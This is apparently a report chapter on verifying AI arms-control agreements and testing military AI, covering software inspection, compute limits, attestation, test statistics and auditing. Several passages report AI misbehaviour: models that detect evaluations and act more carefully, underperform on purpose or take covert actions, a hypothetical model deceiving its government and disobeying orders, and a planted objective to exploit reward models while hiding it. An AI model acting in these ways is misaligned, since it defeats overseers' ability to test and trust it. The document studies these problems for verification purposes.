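*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an option that avoids inspecting software. States would limit features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, weight, endurance or payload, even if their concern was what AI allowed the weapon to do. For example, states that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, because a ban on only the autonomous ones would be difficult to verify. Cold War treaties limited missiles instead of warheads for the same reason.

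This kind of inspection lets inspectors prove whether the visible feature is present, but they have to assume that the feared capability comes with it. States must also give up weapons that have the feature but not the capability. The drone ban would cover remotely piloted drones, for example, which a state may be unwilling to give up.

For the authorisation clause, negotiators could require a hand-operated switch in the firing circuit that someone must close for every shot, so that a standing approval alone could not fire a missile. Inspectors could examine the wiring, though they would have to assume that nobody added a bypass after they left. The switch would prove that a person acted before each shot, but not that the person had any independent reason to believe the display.

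CNAS also suggests regulating conduct that other states can observe, such as how crewless ships behave near other vessels. Those states could check compliance without knowing anything about the algorithm. This approach cannot work for conduct that happens out of sight, such as CNAS's example of the role of AI in nuclear command. The difference between the two batteries is also out of sight, because the officer gives the approval inside a control cabin.

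### Opening part of the software

In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) argues that inspectors could inspect much less of a weapon's software than many experts have assumed. Those experts thought inspectors would need access to all of it, since an AI program that controls the weapon could be in any part they had not seen. A drone, for example, has subsystems for fuel, navigation, targeting, firing and so on. Its owner could open only those involved in the use of force and keep the rest closed, which would be most of them, including the operating system. Mittelsteadt calls the open parts verification zones and the closed parts quarantine zones.

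Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI and trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. If any instructions can come from a closed zone, inspectors cannot rule out AI control. If instructions can come only from a human-controlled source in an open zone, the system complies. To make the tracing easier, the owner could route all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that blocks unauthorised sources and that inspectors could read in full. Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version in which a closed navigation program may send target coordinates through the checkpoint but not an order to fire.

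Battery B could pass this inspection because its order to fire comes from an ordinary program in an open zone, acting on a person's approval. As in battery A, the AI classifier in the closed zone supplies only a label. But in battery B the label determines when the weapon fires, with no further human decision. Inspectors who checked only where the command came from would miss this. They would catch it if they asked whether a change of label could make the weapon fire without further human action.

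If the treaty adopted that question as its test, the checkpoint could reject any approval given before the target was detected. This method fits the authorisation clause better than the other software methods. However, it requires states to design weapons with separable subsystems, and Mittelsteadt accepts that many current systems are too interconnected. He also expects some loss of speed and cybersecurity, because every instruction has to pass through one point and rivals learn how that point works.

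States that refused to reveal any software could still let inspectors look for AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI uses most. If the firing subsystem contains no AI chip and has no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. The reasoning resembles the New START test for non-nuclear objects, which checks for the neutrons that plutonium always emits. The absence of an AI chip is weaker evidence, because an ordinary processor can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt recommends this method only as a first check before a closer inspection.

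### Counting computing power

Researchers designed CSET's zones and CNAS's external limits for weapons, but two of the most detailed verification schemes are meant to control large general-purpose AI models. These models require thousands of specialised chips, so a limit on computing power can substitute for a limit on what a model can do.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments such as those of the United States and China could verify an agreed limit on training. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Operators would keep a register of the work their chips had done, and inspectors would repeat some of that work to see whether the results matched. If the confirmed work accounted for nearly all the chip time, too little would remain for a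 large secret training run. Operators could also put chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

The computation an operator declares would not exactly match what its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. To repeat the work without exposing secrets, inspectors would also need a data centre that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

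*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The technical layers use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could provide evidence of a violation on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and Baker and colleagues say that states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

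Their scheme covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They list limits on military models among the rules it might verify, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work of 10,000 chips, the missing 1 per cent would equal 100 chips running full time. That is far too few to train a leading general-purpose model. It is probably many more than a vehicle-recognition network like Shaya's needs, and changing battery A into battery B would need no training.

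Fujimoto and Benz propose limits on computing power for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. An earlier result gives reason for doubt. In Rivera and colleagues' crisis simulations, GPT-4-Base was far more likely than GPT-4 to choose nuclear attack. The main difference between the two models was safety training, which normally uses a small share of total computing power, so a computing limit might not distinguish between them.

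### Fingerprints and attestation

Inspectors who have examined a program need a way to recognise it later. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Mittelsteadt's example reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or create a second file that matches it. Inspectors could therefore take the fingerprint home without learning anything about the code, and compare it with one taken from the program at their next visit.

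A matching fingerprint proves that the file has not changed, but not that the weapon is running that file or that the file contains everything that affects when the weapon fires. In the two batteries, the approvals are data that change every day. The batteries match if the fingerprint leaves the approvals out, but including them makes both fingerprints change so often that the comparison is useless.

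Attestation provides evidence about what a device is running. A protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and AI model in use, then signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector can compare a signed fingerprint from a test with one from a system in service. Scher and Thiergart consider the method mostly solved in principle, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a determined government. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a false fingerprint. They report that in 2024 the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, worked on only one chip at a time, and that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Attestation is especially hard to secure on a weapon, because the owner can keep it in a workshop unobserved for years.

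Continuous monitoring would leave less time for tampering. Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a device that regularly calculates and broadcasts the fingerprint. Another device could measure a working computer's faint electromagnetic emissions and report any unfamiliar pattern. In a related experiment, researchers detected malicious software from its emissions more than 99 per cent of the time. Both devices were theoretical in 2021. Worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can all alter emissions, and all are likely in the field. A weapon's owner would also object to any broadcast that might help an enemy find it.

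### Identity and behaviour

Fingerprints and attestation prove that a model is the one the state declared. Verifying a limit on what a weapon may do requires proof that the model will act within that limit, including in situations nobody has tested. Identification was enough for the SS-25 because the missile's range followed from its design. Once inspectors knew which missile was in the canister, they knew roughly how far it could fly.

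Software behaves differently depending on its settings, data and surroundings. For example, the display with the 300-knot rule would keep the same fingerprint if its owner moved it from an empty ocean to an airport approach, but its threat labels would no longer be reliable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the performance of AI weapons can also drift after deployment. An identity check would not detect this drift if conditions changed while the program stayed the same.

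States could try to test a model's behaviour and then use its fingerprint to show that the tested model is the one in service. Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for this. Inspectors must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure the property that matters. Attestation helps with the first condition and secure hardware with the second. The third depends on evaluation science, which they say is still at an early stage. Tests may not reveal everything a model can do, the model may underperform on purpose or be made to by its developer, and some risks appear only when the model interacts with the world. Even well-designed tests cover a limited number of cases.

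Baker and colleagues also distinguish complying with a technical rule from achieving its purpose. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below the permitted level on a risk test without knowing whether the test measures the risk. With the two batteries, they could simulate hundreds of incoming missiles, have an officer approve firing at each one, and correctly find that neither battery ever fired without approval. To expose battery B, they would need to give a standing approval in the test and then have the officer do nothing.

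### What an update changes

An inspection covers only the software present on the day. CNAS points out that after the inspectors leave, a state could install a different version across its whole force, much faster than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. Until states can solve this problem, CNAS considers intrusive inspection a weak method when a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its software.

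After any update, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the declared one, so inspectors can't use it to prove the system's identity until they record the new fingerprint. Restoring the evidence about behaviour takes longer, because they have to repeat their tests on the new version. The fingerprint also can't show whether the update corrected a spelling mistake on a menu or removed the approval step. If one update in 1,000 concealed a violation, 999 of every 1,000 mismatches would be false alarms, and inspectors would probably stop treating a mismatch as a sign of cheating.

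Scher and Thiergart note that AI developers often alter a model between outside evaluation and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change, so that a developer could show that the new model differs only slightly from the tested one. Such a record could limit how much a model changes, but a small change to a file may have a large effect on what a weapon does. For example, changing a single setting might make an approval last 24 hours instead of covering one target.

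Monitoring for updates might also cause alarm in a crisis. In an example from CNAS, a state improves its software on the eve of a conflict, the update sets off an alert, and other states conclude that the state has broken the agreement. Armed forces have good reasons to fix known faults before a war, so harmless updates would set off the most alerts just when rivals were least likely to believe they were harmless.

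States could avoid the problem by putting the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite, but this would also preserve any errors in the code. A treaty that froze Patriot's software, for example, would have prevented or delayed the tighter criteria that the British board of inquiry wanted. A better treaty would freeze only the short program that checks for human approval and let each state keep improving its classifier.

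### Whether access can replace a test of behaviour

Fujimoto and Benz claim that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They imagine two countries that sign an arms-control agreement while each uses its own model to help make decisions. If one country's model deceived its government and acted against orders, that country might break an agreement it had intended to keep. Every official could honestly tell inspectors that the country was complying, because none of them would know about the violation.

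Inspectors could find problems in a military AI system by testing it, but even if it tested well, they could not be sure how it would behave in a real crisis. Researchers discovered the deception and disobedience that concern Fujimoto and Benz by testing models in simulations. A government could run similar tests on a rival's model and object to what it found.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verification. They argue that greater access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors can visit a data centre instead of relying on chips that report their own location, or sit beside the engineers during an evaluation instead of relying on attestation. Both examples concern where the chips are or which model is running. Scher and Thiergart do not claim that access would reveal how a model will behave, and they concede that many important properties may remain impossible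 to verify even if the security problems are solved. Their position on verifying behaviour is therefore closer to Fujimoto and Benz's than their general optimism suggests.

Access to people may be more useful for verifying the authorisation clause, because everyone in battery B's crew knows that an officer signs one approval each morning. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple methods with precedents, but say that their success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. They had the staff of AI projects in mind, whereas soldiers in a rival's army would face much greater risks if they spoke, and an informant in a small crew would be hard to conceal.

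CNAS's external limits restrict observable features of a weapon instead of its software's behaviour. A ban on small armed drones would be easier to verify than a limit on their software, but a successful inspection would show nothing about how the software behaves. This substitution works when a dangerous capability needs particular equipment. No external feature corresponds to a promise that a language model will not recommend nuclear escalation. Negotiators could at most offer a narrower promise, for example that no cable connects the model's computer to the launch system. Inspectors could check that if they were allowed into the building, but the model's advice could still mislead the people who read it.

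How quickly a state could reverse a limit also matters. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, held that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. To gain much from cheating on the INF Treaty, a state would have had to build and hide many missiles. Battery B's owner, by contrast, could move an entire force from individual to standing approvals with one order on the first morning of a war, and an annual inspection would detect the change too late. A hand-operated switch would take longer to defeat, because technicians would have to rewire every launcher, and the other side might discover the work before they finished.

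## Testing a system for hidden assumptions

An inspector from a rival state may never get to run a weapon's software, but the weapon's owner can test it repeatedly. These tests usually check whether the system meets its specification. A false assumption can go undetected because testers who share it are unlikely to include the cases in which it fails.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all cases. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a run becomes. Statisticians look for the value of p at which its probability drops to 5 per cent:

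(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate is below about 0.1 per cent with the same confidence.

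The bound on the failure rate holds only for cases like those in the test. Suppose the system advises officers in crises, 5 per cent of real crises are unlike any in the test, and the system fails in a fifth of those. Even if it never fails in the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, which is ten times the bound of 0.1 per cent.

| Test programme | Failures expected | Bound from the rule of three | True failure rate |
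|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 familiar crises | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 familiar crises | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3,000 crises in the same mix as real ones | 30 | Does not apply | 1% |

Testing ten times as many familiar crises improves the system's test record but doesn't make the system any safer. Fourteen trials of the unfamiliar kind would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, but it is hard to know which kind of crisis to try.

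Trials that are too similar also weaken the result. If testers write 30 scenarios and make 100 slight variations of each, the system may pass or fail all 100 variations of a scenario together. The 3,000 results could then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is 10 per cent.

Using a test repeatedly has a similar effect. A system that fails in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If developers submit 20 versions that are equally bad but fail on different cases, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US rules for operational testing of AI, requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This prevents developers from adjusting a system to fit the test, but a manager could still resubmit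 new versions until one passes.

A test also cannot settle how low the failure rate has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide how much of it society will accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a substitute because AI fails differently and less predictably than people. The comparison with people still seems reasonable for satellite searches, where the alternative is an overworked analyst. It is less reassuring for attack warnings, because one false assumption could cause the same false alarm in every copy of the software, while tired officers would probably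 make different mistakes from one another.

### Changed sensors and terrain

Testers can look for false assumptions in an image detector by trying it in conditions missing from its training data. This can reveal that the detector relies on a particular background, season, sensor or viewing angle. Shaya's radar networks failed this kind of test on new scenes, and an experimental US Air Force program failed one in 2021.

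The US manual similarly requires that the independent test data share no items with the training data and include both familiar examples and new ones from outside the training conditions. It also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment where the system will work. For a detector that searches a rival's territory, hidden bases will be missing from both the test data and what the testers know of that environment.

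Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual, varies conditions according to a plan, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause than it was in the Air Force's test. Suppose testers list six conditions (sensor, angle, season, terrain, camouflage and vehicle type), each with four possible values. There are 4,096 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different conditions. Those tests would probably catch a detector that fails only on snow seen from overhead. They might miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine, and they would miss one that depends on a condition the testers didn't list.

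The proportions in a test can also hide an assumption. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would make rare false alarms look negligible, so testers have to recalculate the results for the proportions they expect in use.

Testers often lack the correct answers for images of a rival's territory. They can still use differential testing, which means running two systems on the same images and investigating every disagreement. This method cannot find an assumption that both systems share, so a detector from another country would be a better second system than one trained on the same archive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, American law now bars the Defense Department from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though it allows waivers for research and evaluation.

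### Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, testers run the same case twice with one feature changed. Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles as launchers, and testers digitally remove the fence from each picture. If 30 labels change, those 30 labels depended on the fence. When Shaya blacked out vehicles and retrained the network, the result showed how much a network could learn from the ground. A counterfactual test does not retrain the system, so it shows what the existing system uses.

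When testers remove something from a picture, the detector may react to smudges left by the editing. They can check for this by removing something irrelevant, such as a bush, in the same way. They will still find only the dependencies they think to look for. For example, they won't think to erase tyre tracks unless they suspect that the detector relies on them.

An obvious way to test software that advises governments is to change the country in a scenario. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, before their work on nuclear decisions. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios about unnamed states, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. At least two other people reviewed each scenario for wording that might favour an answer. The researchers then inserted the names of real countries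 to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

In one scenario, a state declares a border treaty void, claiming it is unequal. The disputed land contains important natural resources, and the state's adviser must choose between accepting the treaty and quickly moving troops into the area. The researchers used this scenario with China and Russia, India and Pakistan, Germany and France, and other pairs, with each country taking both roles.

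When models had to choose between force and no force, Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. When the models could also choose to threaten force, the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended using force more often than the large version, by 26 percentage points. A test of one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even in the same family.

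The 100 cooperation scenarios are closer to arms control, since they concern joining, breaking and enforcing agreements. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five main countries more than 75 per cent of the time. The models generally gave uncooperative advice more often to Russia, China and India than to the United States and the United Kingdom. If an analyst used such a model to predict whether Russia would keep an agreement, the model might start from a lower estimate of compliance than it would for the United Kingdom, though the researchers did not test predictions.

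Some of the difference could have come from the scenarios, because each country appeared only in those that made sense for it. For example, a state without a navy cannot impose a blockade. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios common to all five countries, the results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a country's type of government may influence the advice. India does not fit this explanation well, because it is a democracy but the models' advice on force and cooperation placed it closer to China and Russia.

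Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also has no correct answers. The United States and India have different forces and allies, so good advice to each might differ. The results show that the models' advice depends on the country, but not which advice is wrong. The same difficulty applies to the "model objectivity" that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, demanded in a memo of January 2026. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the institute's technology policy director, Mark Dalton, asking what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

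Treaty monitoring allows a cleaner version of the test. Testers could give a system the same photographs, treaty text and notifications twice, changing only the name of the country that owns the launchers. The country's identity should not affect whether six launchers exceed a limit of five. If the answer changes, the system has used its assumptions about the country as evidence of a violation.

The size of the benchmark can also mislead, because each scenario produced 166 questions on average and the answers are probably related. If a system passed 66,473 independent trials without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.005 per cent. With 400 independent trials, one for each scenario, the bound would be 0.75 per cent. Jensen and colleagues sensibly based their margins of error on the scenarios, not the individual questions.

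### Reworded but equivalent inputs

Two officers will seldom describe a crisis in the same words. If a system gives them different advice about the same facts, its advice depends on some feature of the wording. Testers can look for this by writing several equivalent descriptions of a crisis and comparing the system's answers.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five language models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models wrote their own recommendations instead of choosing from a list. The researchers compared the recommendations using another language model, which scores how much two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They calibrated the score on answers to general-knowledge questions,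 where replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the words gave 0.37. They treated any score above 0.25 as a real difference in meaning.

The researchers first measured how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at its default level of randomness, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. They repeated this 20 times for each model. All five models' answers differed by much more than wording alone could explain, and GPT-4's varied most. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The second recommended a hotline to the other government, 200 million dollars for automated defences, and permission to use flares and sound cannons.

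The researchers then wrote 20 equivalent versions of the prompt and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The answers still differed in meaning, so an officer's choice of words could affect the advice. But the effect was modest, similar to that of repeating an identical question at a temperature of 0.2, and it was smaller for GPT-4. Randomness had a much larger effect at the default temperature of 1. The researchers say in the abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than randomness does, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

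The score also has a weakness for military use because it measures differences in meaning but not their consequences. The two GPT-4 answers were both fairly cautious, and a president could have followed much of the advice in each. Yet the pair scored almost twice as high as the average pair in which the researchers had deliberately changed the meaning. Two answers that differed only in that one said "fire" and the other "do not fire" might score lower than both. A test of a fielded system should therefore also record the decision each answer recommends, such as using force or contacting the other side.

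When Shrivastava and colleagues replaced country names with colours, most models were about as inconsistent as before. This does not contradict Jensen and colleagues' finding, because a model could vary just as much from one answer to the next while recommending force more often to one country than to another.

Rewording cannot expose an assumption that affects every version equally, but a larger change sometimes can. For example, Touchent's translation of a crisis scenario from English into Japanese revealed that Claude had given deaths no weight when the rules did not mention them.

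### Simulated crises

Some assumptions have a visible effect only over a series of events. Testers can look for them by simulating a crisis in which, for example, the rival announces a missile test, launches the missile and then answers the hotline. If the system's assessment is the same without the announcement, the system is ignoring that safeguard. The escalation experiments with language models used simulations mainly to measure aggression, but testers could also use simulations to check individual safeguards.

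Simulations can also include the crew. The US manual tells testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. For example, testers could insert a false alarm and put the evidence against it on another screen, then compare crews that have the software with crews that do not. This would measure automation bias in the people who will use the system, with the displays they will have.

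Simulations are least reliable for testing assumptions about the adversary, because someone has to invent the adversary. The manual allows testers to use existing defence planning scenarios and artificial data. If the developers trained the system on the same scenarios, the test will confirm whatever the planners already believed. A planning program that treats every crisis as zero-sum will do well against a simulated rival that wants whatever hurts the other side. Testers could ask separate teams to write rivals with different motives, including one that wants to keep an agreement but communicates badly. If the system rates this rival as hostile as an aggressor, it probably has a built-in assumption of hostility.

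Full simulations are slow, which limits how much testers can learn from a clean record. A team that runs one simulation a day for a month gets about 30 trials, and a system that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 10 per cent.

### Expert attempts to provoke failure

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, experts look for inputs that make a system fail. They might paint a launcher to resemble a lorry, corrupt the training data or write a misleading intelligence report. The manual requires realistic tests against such techniques. In treaty monitoring, a team that tries to hide launchers from its own side's detector is also testing ways a rival could cheat.

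A clever opponent can exploit an assumption that would rarely cause a failure by chance, and red-teaming is the best way to find such assumptions. But the results do not give a failure rate. If the red team succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, the system will not necessarily fail in 40 per cent of real cases, because the team chose the hardest cases it could think of. If the team never succeeds, the rule of three does not apply, because its attempts are not a random sample of what a rival might try. The team may also have failed because it had too little time or shared the developers' blind spots.

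Red-teaming works well alongside ordinary trials. Once experts find one case that defeats the system, testers can produce many similar cases and measure how often the system fails on them. They then need an estimate of how common such cases are in real use, which may have to come from intelligence analysts. Testers could discover the unfamiliar 5 per cent of crises in the earlier example this way.

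Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" from safety engineering and loosened their meaning. A few days of trying to make a chatbot misbehave differs from a structured search for hazards in a weapon. Anyone who reads that a system "passed red-teaming" needs to know who attacked it, for how long and with what access.

### Evaluation awareness

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the trials. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, a clean trial record does not show how often it will fail in use.

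Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and records came from tests and which came from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

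None of this work concerned military systems, and a network that only labels vehicles has no obvious way to recognise a test. A language model that advises officers might also treat a real warning as an exercise, which may be just as serious a mistake. Nearly every nuclear crisis in its training or testing was fictional or historical, so a model that assumed every new one was an exercise would almost always be right. Test ranges also embed assumptions. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations.

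Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work. This is practical for satellite analysis, which has plenty of records, but much less so for nuclear crises. Testers can also examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognised a test.

### What national rules require

Britain and NATO mostly set general duties for testing military AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), directs project teams to verify and validate AI systems throughout their lives. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that each AI application should have an explicit, well-defined use, and that testing should cover its safety, security and robustness within that use. A system kept to its defined use will meet fewer unfamiliar cases, provided that commanders respect that limit in a crisis. NATO's revised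 2024 strategy also called for alliance-wide testing arrangements, though members remain responsible for their own forces.

American rules are more detailed. Besides independent test data, the manual requires a record of each dataset's origins and limits, a description of what each model can and cannot do, and a plan for monitoring the system after delivery. Testers must also help detect when incoming data begin to differ from the training data. These rules would cover the launcher detector. But as issued in December 2024, the manual did not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It therefore left out the systems in most of the crisis experiments. Rules for generative AI and reinforcement learning are to be added when suitable test procedures mature.

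Two Department of Defense guidebooks offer advice for earlier stages of development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed, and for calibrated trust, meaning that users rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies. The guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) adds adversarial testing, assurance cases and runtime assurance, which monitors a system while it operates.

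In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the defence department to create a team that will write a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must use it to assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. There appears to be no public confirmation that the team exists.

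The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. The section lets the team choose the tests, so it does not guarantee that anyone will look for hidden assumptions. It also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A program that a few dozen specialists use to check missile bases or assess attack warnings could fall below that number, even if much depended on it.

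Other parts of the act may matter more for treaty monitoring, because intelligence agencies do much of that work. According to Lawfare, Section 6602 requires each agency to track the efficacy, safety and trustworthiness of its AI systems, and Section 6603 requires risk-based testing standards for common uses.

These requirements compete with pressure for speed. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses them alongside Hegseth's January memo, which calls for an "AI-first" force and includes a "model parity" requirement, under which the department should be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of release. Thirty days is enough time to run thousands of automated questions but only a few dozen exercises with a crew. Each new model also starts with no test record of its own.

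The main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, may also change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited the growing threat and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often in future.

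The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, keep testing after purchase, and store the benchmarks in a shared repository. Sharing the benchmarks would save work, but developers might then train on the tests. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their scenarios for this reason.

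Congress is also considering a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House bill of 22 July 2026 would create one, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Reports of failures in use could show testers which unfamiliar cases they had left out. The Senate had not begun debating its own version when the House voted, although one of its panels had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Section 1533 requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees on its progress, but it does not provide for showing test results to another state.

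## Auditing data, models and design records

Testers who can only give a system inputs and read its outputs have to guess which assumptions to look for. An auditor with inside access can find clues in the training data, the model's internal calculations and the developers' records. Few testers would think to erase tyre tracks from an image, but an auditor who looked through the training images might notice that tracks lead to nearly every launcher.

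*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a developer's staff have the deepest access to a system, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. A military system has few outside users, so its owner would have to give inside access to auditors who did not build it.

### Training data and labels

An auditor can begin a data audit by counting the launcher images for each combination of base, season, terrain, sensor and viewing angle, and looking for combinations with few images or none. If 4,600 of 5,000 images show a launcher on concrete inside a fence, launchers in other settings are scarce, and any images held back for testing will have the same gap.

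Auditors with access to the data can also run experiments that outsiders cannot, such as retraining a network on images with the vehicles blacked out, as Shaya did.

An auditor also needs to know who labelled the images and what those people already believed. One check is to have a second analyst relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. The share of labels on which the two agree can be misleading when most objects are of one kind, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

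κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each call 100 of 1,000 vehicles launchers, and their labels agree for 940 vehicles. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82 per cent of the vehicles, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The 94 per cent agreement comes mostly from vehicles that obviously aren't launchers. Of the 130 vehicles that at least one analyst called a launcher, they agreed on only 70.

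Analysts can agree on every label and still be wrong. Two analysts who learned from the same handbook that any long shape under a tarpaulin is a launcher will make the same mistake. The auditor therefore has to trace some labels to evidence other than the image, such as an inspection report or a later photograph taken with the tarpaulin off. Some labels may have come from an earlier version of the detector, in which case the new version has inherited the old one's assumptions.

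### A planted objective

A language model's training text is far too long for anyone to read. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could still find an objective that researchers had planted in such a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The team trained its model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so.

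*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version of the model that gave numbers with needless decimal places, added countries' populations in brackets and recommended films at the end of answers about other subjects. These habits looked unrelated but came from the same objective, so an auditor who corrected them one at a time would have left that objective in place.

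Four teams audited the original model without being told what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

The experiment was small, with only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without inside access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show how much each contributed.

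Human teams cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers developed the agents on this same game, so the agents might do worse on another.

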